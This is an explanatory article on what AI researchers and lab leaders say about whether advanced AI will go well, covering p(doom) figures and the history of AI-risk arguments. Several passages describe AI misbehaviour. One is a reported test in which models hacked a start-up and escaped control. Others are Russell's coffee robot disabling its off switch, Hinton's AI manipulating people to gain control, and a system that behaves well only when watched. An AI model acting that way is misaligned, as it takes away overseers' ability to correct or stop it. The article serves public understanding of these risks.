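# What AI researchers and laboratory leaders say publicly about whether advanced AI will turn out well

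## What the statements are about and how to read them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as writing, planning or proving theorems. Researchers have argued since its early days about what would happen if machines could think as well as people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on experts from more than 30 countries, traces the fear of losing control of such machines back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Interviewers now ask the heads of AI companies what will happen, and their answers range from abundance for everyone to human extinction, sometimes with both in a single sentence. These answers are hard to compare because speakers use the same word for different machines and describe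 largely unrelated beliefs as "optimistic".

### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Researcher surveys often use the term "high-level machine intelligence". The frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, prefer "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and each defines it somewhat differently. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard concerns the work a system can do and doesn't mention consciousness or feeling. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, compares it with the approaches of OpenAI's two main rivals. Google DeepMind grades systems on five levels, by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they handle, while Anthropic uses the term "powerful AI" and ties the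 idea closely to risk.

People use the term "AGI" loosely, so a leader who promises that AGI will benefit everyone may be talking about a product already on sale or a machine that nobody has built. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the term extremely vague. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser attributes part of the confusion to the difference between how general a system is and how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.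 Some researchers therefore date AGI to several years ago, and others think today's systems still do not qualify.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and most of the extreme hopes and fears about AI concern it. Many speakers expect it to follow quickly from human-level AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, argues that this might greatly speed up progress because human researchers would no longer limit the pace, and AI might overcome even a shortage of chips or energy by designing better chips.

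### Alignment, control and catastrophe

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value, including in situations unlike its training. Developers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour, so they cannot directly read what a system has learned. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach a location, and nothing in its training would have revealed this. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people judging them that an answer was correct, but did not improve the answers.

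Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it to include both people passively handing over control and AI systems actively undermining it. Bengio and colleagues say the active form would require systems that can evade human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access to do so. Experts who find the scenario implausible mostly argue that systems will never gain the ability, or that monitoring will catch the bad behaviour first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this sort. In July OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk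 says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Such an escape is a warning sign, but it is loss of control in the full sense only if people cannot regain control of the systems.

Misuse is a different risk, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. Solving alignment would not necessarily reduce this risk, since a system that faithfully does what its user wants would also help a user who wants to kill people.

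An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a terrible war from which people recover does not count. Insiders give their estimates of this risk as a p(doom), a stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Some also count misuse, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does in his own figure. Because of these differences, readers cannot tell from two people's figures alone whether they fear the same outcomes or agree about the chance of extinction.

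### Four claims that pass for optimism

"AI can turn out well" is the weakest of the hopeful claims. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made it in June 2025, in an answer included in a list of quotations published by ControlAI, a campaign group. If humanity puts its mind to a problem, he said, "I think we can get there". He described himself as optimistic but also called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". These statements are consistent, because a good outcome can be possible at almost any level of risk. Pichai also argued that a good outcome is more than merely possible, because a high p(doom) would itself push people to cooperate against the danger. That would require people to recognise the danger early enough and agree about it, which they have trouble doing.

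A statement that AI will probably turn out well is a forecast. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and co-founded OpenAI, gave one in February 2025: "I think the probability of a good outcome is like 80% likely."

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote in November 2025 that for AI to deliver its benefits, "it must be designed in the humanist tradition", with people firmly in control. He was describing what a good outcome requires, without saying whether anyone will meet the requirement. Even someone certain that the companies will fail could agree with him. Much of what laboratory leaders say that sounds hopeful is conditional in this way, and readers tend to overlook the condition.

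Finally, a speaker can hold that building advanced AI is better than not building it. Mechanize, an AI company, argued in October 2025 that full automation would make most people "vastly better off". It expected wages to fall below what a person needs to live on, but argued that people also draw income from investments and pensions. Musk went further, telling *The Economist* in July 2026 that even if there were a button to stop AI, humanity perhaps ought not to press it, since the likeliest result is unprecedented plenty, as 凤凰网's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026) reported. Someone can favor building AI and still expect a considerable chance of disaster, if they think the alternative is bad enough. In the same interview, Musk also said that he saw no way of halting AI and that his philosophy was to enjoy the ride, which is closer to resignation than to a judgment that AI is worth building.

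Speakers also mean different things by "well". Musk does not expect people to stay in charge of superintelligence but hopes it will have the right values and care about them, so he counts as good a future that Suleyman rules out. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, has written that if AI systems took humanity's place it "would not be a total moral catastrophe", but most people who ask whether AI will turn out well are not asking about that outcome.

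### Conditional and overall probabilities

Suppose a researcher sees an 80% chance that someone builds human-level AI this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if someone does. The 10% is a conditional probability: it applies only in the case where the machines exist. To get the overall, or unconditional, probability, multiply the two:

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%.

This assumes that weaker AI causes no catastrophe on the same scale. The researcher can truthfully tell one journalist 10%, the risk if human-level AI is built, and another 8%, the overall risk. The two figures are close because the researcher is fairly sure that human-level AI is coming. A colleague who thinks it would be just as dangerous, but gives it only a 20% chance of arriving, would put the overall risk at 2% and sound much less worried.

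Estimates come with several kinds of conditions. When an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in 2011 how likely AI was to lead to human extinction, he answered for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and said he did not know, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that extinction would be more likely than not if countries failed to coordinate. Converting that into an overall p(doom) requires knowing how likely he thought coordination was and how much danger he saw even with it. With invented numbers of a 60% risk without coordination, a 10% risk with it, and even odds of coordination, the overall risk would be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 35%. A newspaper could accurately quote someone with these estimates and report that they think extinction is probable or improbable, depending on which figure it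 used.

Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 80%, with "only 20% chance of annihilation." Headline writers can make this estimate sound hopeful or alarming by choosing which figure to print. The two figures also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is merely bad, such as one with mass unemployment or a new kind of tyranny.

A month later Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and he replied "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. By September 2026 he was telling China Media Group that the odds were about 90% favourable and 10% unfavourable. Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026) reported this under a headline about a personal R2-D2 instead of a machine uprising, and gave the 10% chance of a bad outcome in the line below. If Musk's estimate of the danger fell from 20% to 10%, it halved, though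 the same change sounds modest when described as a rise from 80% to 90% in the chance of a good outcome. But he may not have grown more hopeful at all, since 10% was already the lower end of what he told Cruz, and an unfavourable outcome need not mean annihilation.

### Who is speaking

The academic pioneers of the field include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis lead frontier laboratories. Pichai, Suleyman and Huang are executives at large technology companies that build or sell AI among other products. Safety researchers work mainly on preventing serious harm from AI, either outside the companies, like Eliezer Yudkowsky, or inside them, like Jan Leike at Anthropic. People move between these groups, and often speak publicly because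 of the move.

Some critics reject both the hope and the alarm about AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that the term doesn't refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive, and that talk of endless abundance helps technology companies raise money and escape accountability. They think even asking whether AGI will turn out well assumes too much. Their criticism of the term's definition has held up better than their suggestion that there is little of substance behind it, because AI systems have since learned to do much skilled intellectual work.

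In a paper presented at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Amadori and colleagues tried to sort expert statements by what they predict, and found three "doctrines". Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence keeps control of it and gains such a large military and economic lead that it can easily disarm everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, superintelligence arrives at about the same time, but humanity loses control of it and either dies out or never regains its power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or nearly all human work, while states, markets and the human species survive in recognisable form.

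Dominance and extinction differ almost entirely on whether anyone will solve alignment in time. Replacement differs from both on how much AI can change. The paper places Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, fairly cleanly under dominance, Yudkowsky under extinction, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun under replacement, but says many others hedge across the three. Altman and Amodei are harder to place. Both expect very fast progress and signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but the paper puts their hopeful essays under replacement because the future in those essays still has countries and an economy.

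The scheme is much more useful for identifying what a speaker thinks AI will do than for identifying whether the speaker expects to like it. Replacement covers both people who foresee a golden age and people who foresee mass unemployment, and someone who expects superintelligence to be safe, widely shared and wonderful has no obvious place in the scheme. The authors work at ControlAI and Conjecture, which campaign on the danger of superintelligence, and this may partly explain the gap.

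### Four tests

The first thing to check in any collection of statements, whether it comes from interviews, open letters or a questionnaire, is how they were selected. For example, nearly every entry in ControlAI's list is a warning because the group went looking for warnings, and even Pichai's optimism appears next to his remark about the risk. A reader can use such a list to confirm that a person said something on a given date, but not to judge how common the view is. The same would be true of a company's collection of hopeful quotations.

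A statement is more likely to be sincere if it exposes the speaker to a real loss, such as a job, money or legal liability, because people seldom accept such a loss for a view they do not hold. Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, while Musk gave up nothing by saying that he was enjoying the ride. A chief executive's warning that the company's own product might end the world is harder to judge, because it appears to go against the company's interest but also signals to investors how powerful the product is. 吴 similarly argues that announcements that AGI has arrived shape what investors and markets expect.

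Anonymous speakers can be franker than named ones, who have a reputation to protect and often an employer to please. But an anonymous speaker risks nothing by making a statement, which removes one reason to believe it, and nobody can follow up to ask why they hold that view.

A statement is more informative when it is precise about the event, the period and any conditions. Musk was fairly precise in his reply to Cruz, giving annihilation as the event and five to ten years as the period, whereas no future event could prove Pichai's "we can get there" wrong. But a precisely worded probability estimate may still have little basis. Hinton, who has given several such figures himself, told CNN that anybody who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

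## What researchers said before 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within months reporters were asking AI researchers for their p(doom). Most of the reasoning behind their answers was already old. Researchers had warned that machines might take control or pursue the wrong goal, and one had argued that humanity would not survive without such machines. Others had replied that the danger was remote, or that engineers would fix problems as they came up.

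### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing gave an early warning in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. If thinking machines were possible, he thought, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He didn't explain how this would happen or call it a disaster. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on his remarks, notes that he had in mind intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Turing cheerfully promised them plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. It isn't clear that he dreaded a takeover. He sounds more troubled in another passage from the same year, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Even if people kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing said, humans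 as a species should feel greatly humbled.

Nine years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained why turning off the power might not work. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He used it to dispute the popular belief that machines stay under people's control because they can only give back what people put into them. He argued that a machine that learns can act for reasons its designer has not followed, and can act faster than anyone can work those reasons out, so people may not know when to switch it off until it is too late.

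A machine's speed matters most when it has the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might likewise win on points at the cost of national survival. If people cannot step in once the machine has started, he wrote, they need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. This is very nearly the modern alignment problem. Wiener had no method for making sure the purpose was right, and he doubted that anyone could have an assistant that was both fully intelligent and fully obedient. He also questioned the "naive assumption" that rushing ahead with new powers is always better, which makes him an early advocate of pacing development.

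I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of recursive self-improvement. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that would end in utopia or in extermination. The outcome would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

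I. J. Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A later line says the machine is the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People usually quote that line without the condition, which the filmmaker James Barrat restored in a book excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition is circular, because people would need a docile machine to learn how to keep machines docile. Laboratories that hope to have AI systems do much of the alignment research face the same difficulty.

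Good later changed his mind. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a short autobiography for an award ceremony that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant after Good died. Good had no product to sell and hardly any audience, so there is little reason to doubt he meant it.

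### From Joy's essay to the AAAI panel

Two years after Good's private reversal, Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made a similar fear public. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil's new book quoted a passage in which people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy found the argument hard to dismiss even after he learned that it came from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber.

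The roboticist Hans Moravec gave Joy an economic version of the same story. In it, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space and drive prices beyond what people could pay, though governments might delay this for a long time by taxing the robots' output. Joy thought that computers powerful enough for such machines would exist by about 2030. He most feared self-replication, which he saw as the danger common to robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines built from molecules. He concluded that people should give up research into the most dangerous technologies.

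Joy's friends and critics were more hopeful. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Kurzweil also put humanity's chance of "making it through" at better than even. He admitted that people had always accused him of optimism, even though this estimate left room for a nearly even chance of failure. Joy cited it alongside the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction. Both estimates covered more than AI, but they served much the same purpose as p(doom) does now.

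Joy's essay is weaker on AI than Wiener's article. Joy's argument depends on machines that copy themselves, which Wiener's does not, and it also relies on molecular machines that nobody has built. His warning went against the general interest of the computer industry, but his company, Sun, did not sell robots, so he had little to lose by giving it.

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, asked a panel to look into fears about advanced AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both became prominent sceptics. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The subgroup on long-term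 concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Panellists still wanted more research on checking how complex systems might behave, and some wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion.

The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. Horvitz and Selman limited the comparison because the biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was therefore reassured partly because the field was moving slowly.

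It also hid some disagreement. David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term control, later told an inquirer that many panellists had supported the reassuring wording. He himself would not dismiss an "AI chain reaction" within a few decades, and said he was trying his hardest to make one happen. A newspaper had quoted him as calling the same event an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman wrote that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had come to feel differently, mainly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He added that the field had not foreseen the success of neural networks and that many researchers had moved away from them. This is a reason to discount the panel's confidence about timing, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the panellists were wrong to expect people to stay in control.

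### Builders and sceptics, 2011 to 2018

Shane Legg gave his interview in 2011, a year after DeepMind's founding, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at 5% to 50%. If no war or disaster held up research, he saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second.

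Legg also explained why he was building the technology without working out safety first. He said nobody yet knew how a human-level system would work, so abstract analysis of its dangers would be "very shaky". He expected the study of the risks to stay on the fringe until researchers believed they would live to see such a system. In his account, it would be nearly too late to work on safety by then, and he feared that companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

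By 2015, newspapers were covering the subject. That year Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison implies that the problem is far off and that it will build up slowly enough for people to deal with it when it arrives. But even a distant problem could develop too quickly for that. Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

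In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In June he told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The June remark was a joke and shouldn't be read as a forecast, but the blog post was serious. He didn't co-found OpenAI until December, so the post can't be fully explained by the common criticism that laboratory leaders talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

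In November *The New Yorker* described a conversation between Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the danger of advanced AI widely known. Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Asked why he continued his research, he said that he could give the usual arguments but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The remark is credible because a scientist has little to gain from admitting that curiosity outweighs his fears. It also suggests that researchers may work on AI without expecting it to turn out well.

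*Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of quotations compiled by the research group AI Impacts, shows the same mixture. In 2017 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, called the future "terrifying in all directions". He saw no reason in principle why AI could not destroy humanity, but he doubted that civilisation would survive another century or two without AI. Good had argued something close to this second point in 1965. Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, testified in 2018 that nobody knew how hard it would be to make advanced AI systems follow their operators' values.

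Other researchers were calmer. Yoshua Bengio said in 2018 that scenarios of runaway machines were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", and Gary Marcus, a critic of the field's methods, pointed out that robots had only progressed to opening doors. Both were judging the technology of 2018, so their remarks are poor evidence of what they expected from very different systems.

### Alexander's review

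In 2015, journalists often contrasted worried outsiders such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking with calm "real" AI researchers, usually Ng and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. The blogger Scott Alexander thought this was cherry-picking and compiled his own list in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He included only prestigious people in AI or machine learning, either professors with highly cited papers or well-respected scientists in industry. Each had also made several strong statements about extreme risk or about a near-term "singularity", meaning runaway technological change driven by machines smarter than people.

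With Turing and Good included, the list has 12 names. It disproves the claim that no serious researcher was concerned, but because Alexander chose people for their views, it cannot show how many researchers agreed with them. His selection rule also admitted people who did not seem worried. Moravec welcomed robots as humanity's heirs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calmly predicted that "conventional humans will be less important". Legg clearly belongs on the list. Alexander reports that Legg and his co-founders joined Google on condition that it set up an AI ethics board. This is better evidence of concern than a quotation, because Google could have walked away from the deal over that condition.

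Alexander then reread the sceptics and found that they mainly said human-level AI was nowhere near and banning research would be foolish. The worried researchers agreed with both points. LeCun said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising called for thought and precautions. Eric Horvitz, whom newspapers had presented as a voice of reassurance, said that the stakes justified effort even if the chance was small. Alexander joked that both camps wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic, and differed only in which they said first. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, Krakovna (2015) was pleased to find so little controversy.

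I think Alexander overstated the agreement. People who put the danger at 1% and at 40% can both support hiring a few researchers, because it costs almost nothing. They would disagree once safety required expensive delays. Alexander did identify the main remaining dispute, which was whether progress would be gradual enough to "deal with the problem when we come to it" or would outpace people in a "hard takeoff".

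### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

LeCun also had a reason for calm that didn't depend on when advanced AI would arrive. He said in 2018 that the wish to take over the world is "not correlated with intelligence, it's correlated with testosterone". In September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that humans seek dominance because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank, and that machines, which have no such history, will lack this drive unless somebody builds it in.

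Russell replied in a long discussion on Facebook. Imagine a robot that wants only to fetch coffee, he said, and a person who might switch it off on the way. If the robot can disable the person first, the best plan for getting the coffee includes doing so. The robot needs no hatred, ambition or instinct for survival. The arithmetic is short. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, and let *p* be the chance that the person switches it off before it arrives. The robot can then expect

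1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it disables the person.

The second number is larger whenever *p* is above zero. Almost any other goal would give the same result, because a machine that is switched off can achieve very little. Steve Omohundro, also on Alexander's list, had already argued that advanced systems would develop the same dangerous drives whatever their main goal.

LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee arrives, and that only an incompetent designer would leave out safeguards or a way of adding more later. One safeguard is a penalty *c* for disabling the person, which reduces the value of that plan to 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the person alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. But the penalty has to cover every way of avoiding the switch, such as locking the kitchen door or talking the person out of using it, and designers will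 not think of them all. They also cannot count on adding the missing penalties later, because a robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people from changing that goal.

Russell's own remedy was to leave the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 2 to the person or to do harm worth −1. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

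If the person can see which case it is and will stop the harmful one, leaving the switch alone is worth

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

The machine does better by letting the person switch it off, but only while it remains uncertain and believes that the person judges well.

Russell is right about the logic. LeCun correctly said that intelligence does not bring a lust for power, but Russell's argument never assumed that it does. The argument does assume a machine that plans well, knows about the switch and pursues its goal single-mindedly, and a toy model cannot establish that real systems are like this. A robot could also guard its switch without being anywhere near able to take over the world. LeCun assumes that designers write a machine's goals and add clauses where needed, but developers train current systems, and the agent that ran to the coin's old location had learned a goal that nobody wrote.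 AI Impacts also records a more modest claim by LeCun from the same discussion. He expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but saw no high risk of building an existential threat by accident. The comparison is fair only if people survive the early mistakes and learn from them.

### Optimism that rested on gradual progress

Some safety researchers had a similar hope while accepting much of Russell's argument. In 2019 and 2020, Robert Long and Asya Bergal of AI Impacts interviewed people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. These included Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI; Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, then doctoral students at Russell's research centre in Berkeley; and the economist Robin Hanson. Long and Bergal also spoke to the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

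All of them expected AI to improve without a sudden jump. Shah's main reason for optimism was that developers would probably fix problems as they arose, and Christiano and Gleave gave the same reason among others. On this view, weaker systems go wrong first, in ways that people can see and survive, and developers stop to repair them before building stronger ones. Hillis also relied on adjustment in his answer to Joy, but Shah, Christiano and Gleave identified developers as the people who would do it.

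Shah put the chance that AI systems would be safe without extra intervention at about 90%. He was an optimist compared with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They expected faster progress and much worse odds. In most industries, though, a 10% chance of something going badly wrong would not count as optimistic. Christiano later published more worrying figures.

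Bergal noticed that little of the reasoning was technical, although she interviewed mostly technical people. They argued, for example, that researchers will correct a broken system instead of patching it and releasing it again, and that problems that look hopeless are often solved within about ten years. An economist or a sociologist might be better able than a programmer to judge the first claim. The institute's researchers expected commercial pressure to reward quick patches instead. Gleave himself thought the field was paying too little attention to making systems safe and reliable.

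Gradual progress helps only with faults that people notice. A system that learned to behave well when watched could improve slowly for years without the visible failure that the optimists were counting on. Shah and Christiano said that evidence of how the relevant institutions handle safety problems could change their minds, which made their optimism easier to test than Ng's or LeCun's.

### Whose remarks survived

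Most of the pre-2023 statements still quoted today came from people who were famous, or later became so, or who said something memorable. Alexander Kruel interviewed Legg for a series on the risks of AI, and its index, *Interview series on risks from AI*, names more than two dozen other researchers, including the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and many professors whom hardly anyone quotes now. People still quote Legg's answers because he went on to build one of the leading laboratories. They remember Ng's remark about Mars because it is funny, and have forgotten longer, duller statements of the same view.

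The people who collected these views also had their own purposes. AI Impacts warns of "strong selection bias" in both the people and the remarks it chose to quote. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) was not a neutral account of the sceptics' case. It classified their views, compared them with other kinds of scientific scepticism and proposed ways to reduce scepticism about AI risk. On the other side, Etzioni polled AI researchers to show that experts saw no threat. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not addressed the argument that made Bostrom's book influential.

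The public record from those years leaves out researchers who kept quiet. Alexander quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field had to take the issue very seriously. Russell was trying to win such people over and may have overestimated their concern. If he was right, the public record understates how worried the field was.

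## Interviews and personal probabilities of catastrophe

Some of the private concern that Stuart Russell described became public in 2023, when interviewers began asking well-known researchers for their p(doom). They often asked Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio had recently become more worried about the danger, but LeCun had not, and he thought the question hardly warranted a numerical answer.

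### Hinton

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 specifically to warn that unchecked AI development could endanger humanity, according to Fortune (2023). He told an interviewer, "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, and now thought it was close. There is good reason to think he meant the warning, because a scientist gains little by announcing that he regrets his life's work, as Fortune (2026) summarised his position. At 75, however, he gave up less by resigning than a mid-career researcher would have.

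Hinton's main argument resembles Russell's coffee robot example. In a May 2023 talk that AI Impacts quotes, he predicted that someone would sooner or later let AI systems create their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a larger goal. Such a system would quickly work out that more control helps with almost anything. If it were much smarter than people, it could get that control without robots or weapons by manipulating people into acting for it.

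Hinton has given several probabilities, not all for the same outcome. In February 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that 10% would be a reasonable figure to give governments for the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In June 2024 he said he put the existential threat above 50%, "but I don't say that because there's other people think it's less". Fortune reported that in a later television interview he said the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk. Most lists now give his estimate as 10–20%. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%.

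His private figure is so much higher than his public one because he gives weight to people who disagree with him. Suppose his own estimate is 50% and the colleagues he has in mind average 5%, a number invented for illustration. To arrive at 15%, he would give his own view a weight *w* such that

0.50 × *w* + 0.05 × (1 − *w*) = 0.15,

which makes *w* about 0.22. He would be trusting his colleagues' judgment more than three times as much as his own. This is a sensible thing to do for someone who calls such numbers gut feeling. But it also means that his public figure partly repeats what other experts think, so anyone who averages it with theirs counts their opinions twice.

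*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example Hinton gave *The Atlantic* in September 2026 of how a harmless goal could turn deadly. A moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, whereas a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could have a better world to live in. Hinton said that more intelligence could therefore make AI safer if its main concern were human well-being, but that at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it. Such a system could understand what people meant and still have no reason to act on it.

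Much of Hinton's hope depends on changing that main concern. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, Rogelberg (2025) reports Hinton's proposal that companies build AI to behave like a mother. Hinton told GZERO Media (2025) that smarter things generally end up in charge of less smart ones, so people should stop trying to dominate AI and instead make it care about them. His proposal describes successful alignment but not how to achieve it.

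By October 2026, politics had also given Hinton some hope. He said on a podcast that taking part in a closed briefing for US senators had left him slightly more optimistic, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he liked an idea raised there, that AI companies should have to prove a system safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. He did not expect AI development to stop and thought its benefits too great to refuse, but he thought governments had only a year or two to prepare.

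In November, Kennedy asked him whether AI might really exterminate humanity. "I think there is a significant chance of that," he replied (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He added that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort.

### Bengio, LeCun and Ng

Bengio dismissed scenarios of runaway machines in 2018, but by 2023 he was asking people, "Please give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry." He had been asking for weeks, and nobody had convinced him. He put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20%. The quotation appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

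Bengio is worried mainly because companies are trying to build a machine smarter than people, and nobody knows how to be sure it won't turn against people. He told the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that disagreement among experts was a warning, because it meant science didn't yet know whether AI could be dangerous, and that people should therefore act to protect themselves. One can accept this argument for precaution without estimating p(doom), but deciding how much protection is justified requires some estimate of the risk.

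Some lists give Bengio's p(doom) as 50%. Without his exact words, a reader can't tell whether he became more worried or whether someone presented his estimate for one step of the argument, such as the risk once human-level AI exists, as the overall risk. In June 2025 he compared continuing on the current path to playing Russian roulette with humanity, without giving a percentage. In November 2026 he was still worried that society was not ready, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

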